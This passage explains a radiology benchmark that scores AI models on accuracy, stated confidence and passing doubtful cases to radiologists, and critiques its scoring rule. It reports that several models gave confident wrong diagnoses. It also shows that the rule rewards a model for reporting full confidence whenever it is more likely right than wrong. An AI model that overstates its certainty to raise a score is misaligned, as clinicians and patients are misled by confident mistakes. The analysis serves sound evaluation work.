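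In the new version, a right answer with high confidence earns full points, a wrong one loses the same number, and "I don't know" scores zero. The Decoder reports these results for 16 models and a panel of radiologists:

| Measure | Best result |
|---|---|
| Score combining accuracy and confidence, out of 2,000 | Radiologists, with 988.7; the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758 |
| Accuracy of the models | Gemini 3 Pro, close to the radiologists |
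| Passing doubtful cases to a person | Muse Spark 1.1 |

The ranking therefore depends on what we measure, and accuracy alone would have selected a different model from either of the other two measures.

Several leading models made many wrong diagnoses with high confidence. Open-weight models and models built for medicine tended to attempt nearly every case and were often wrong. The developers think several models would have scored much better if they had declined more cases.

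An invented example shows how large that effect can be. The maximum score is 2,000 points over 200 cases, or ten per case. A model that answers every case with full confidence and gets 120 right and 80 wrong scores 400. If it declined 40 of the 80 cases it would have got wrong, it would score 800, more than any of the tested models. Declining 50 cases at random would instead lower its expected score to 300. Declining raises the score only if the model can tell which of its answers are doubtful.

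The scoring rule also has a flaw if the deduction for a wrong answer equals the reward for a right one at every confidence level. Let *w* be the points at stake and *p* the chance of being right. The average score is then *w*(2*p* − 1), which is positive whenever *p* is above 50% and grows with *w*. A model with a 60% chance of being right averages one point with five at stake and two points with ten, so it scores best by reporting full confidence. The rule encourages a model to report accurately whether *p* is above 50%, but not how far above. To encourage accurate reports, the deduction would have to grow faster than the reward, as it does under a proper scoring rule. A threshold of 50% is also low for a diagnosis, where a confident mistake can do far more harm than passing the case to a radiologist.

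Outsiders can't yet check much of this. According to *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025), the lab kept the first version's cases and answers private and had its own radiologists do the scoring. Keeping the material private stops developers from training on the test, but other researchers have to take the scoring on trust. The lab has announced a full paper on the second version and plans to add new models as they appear.
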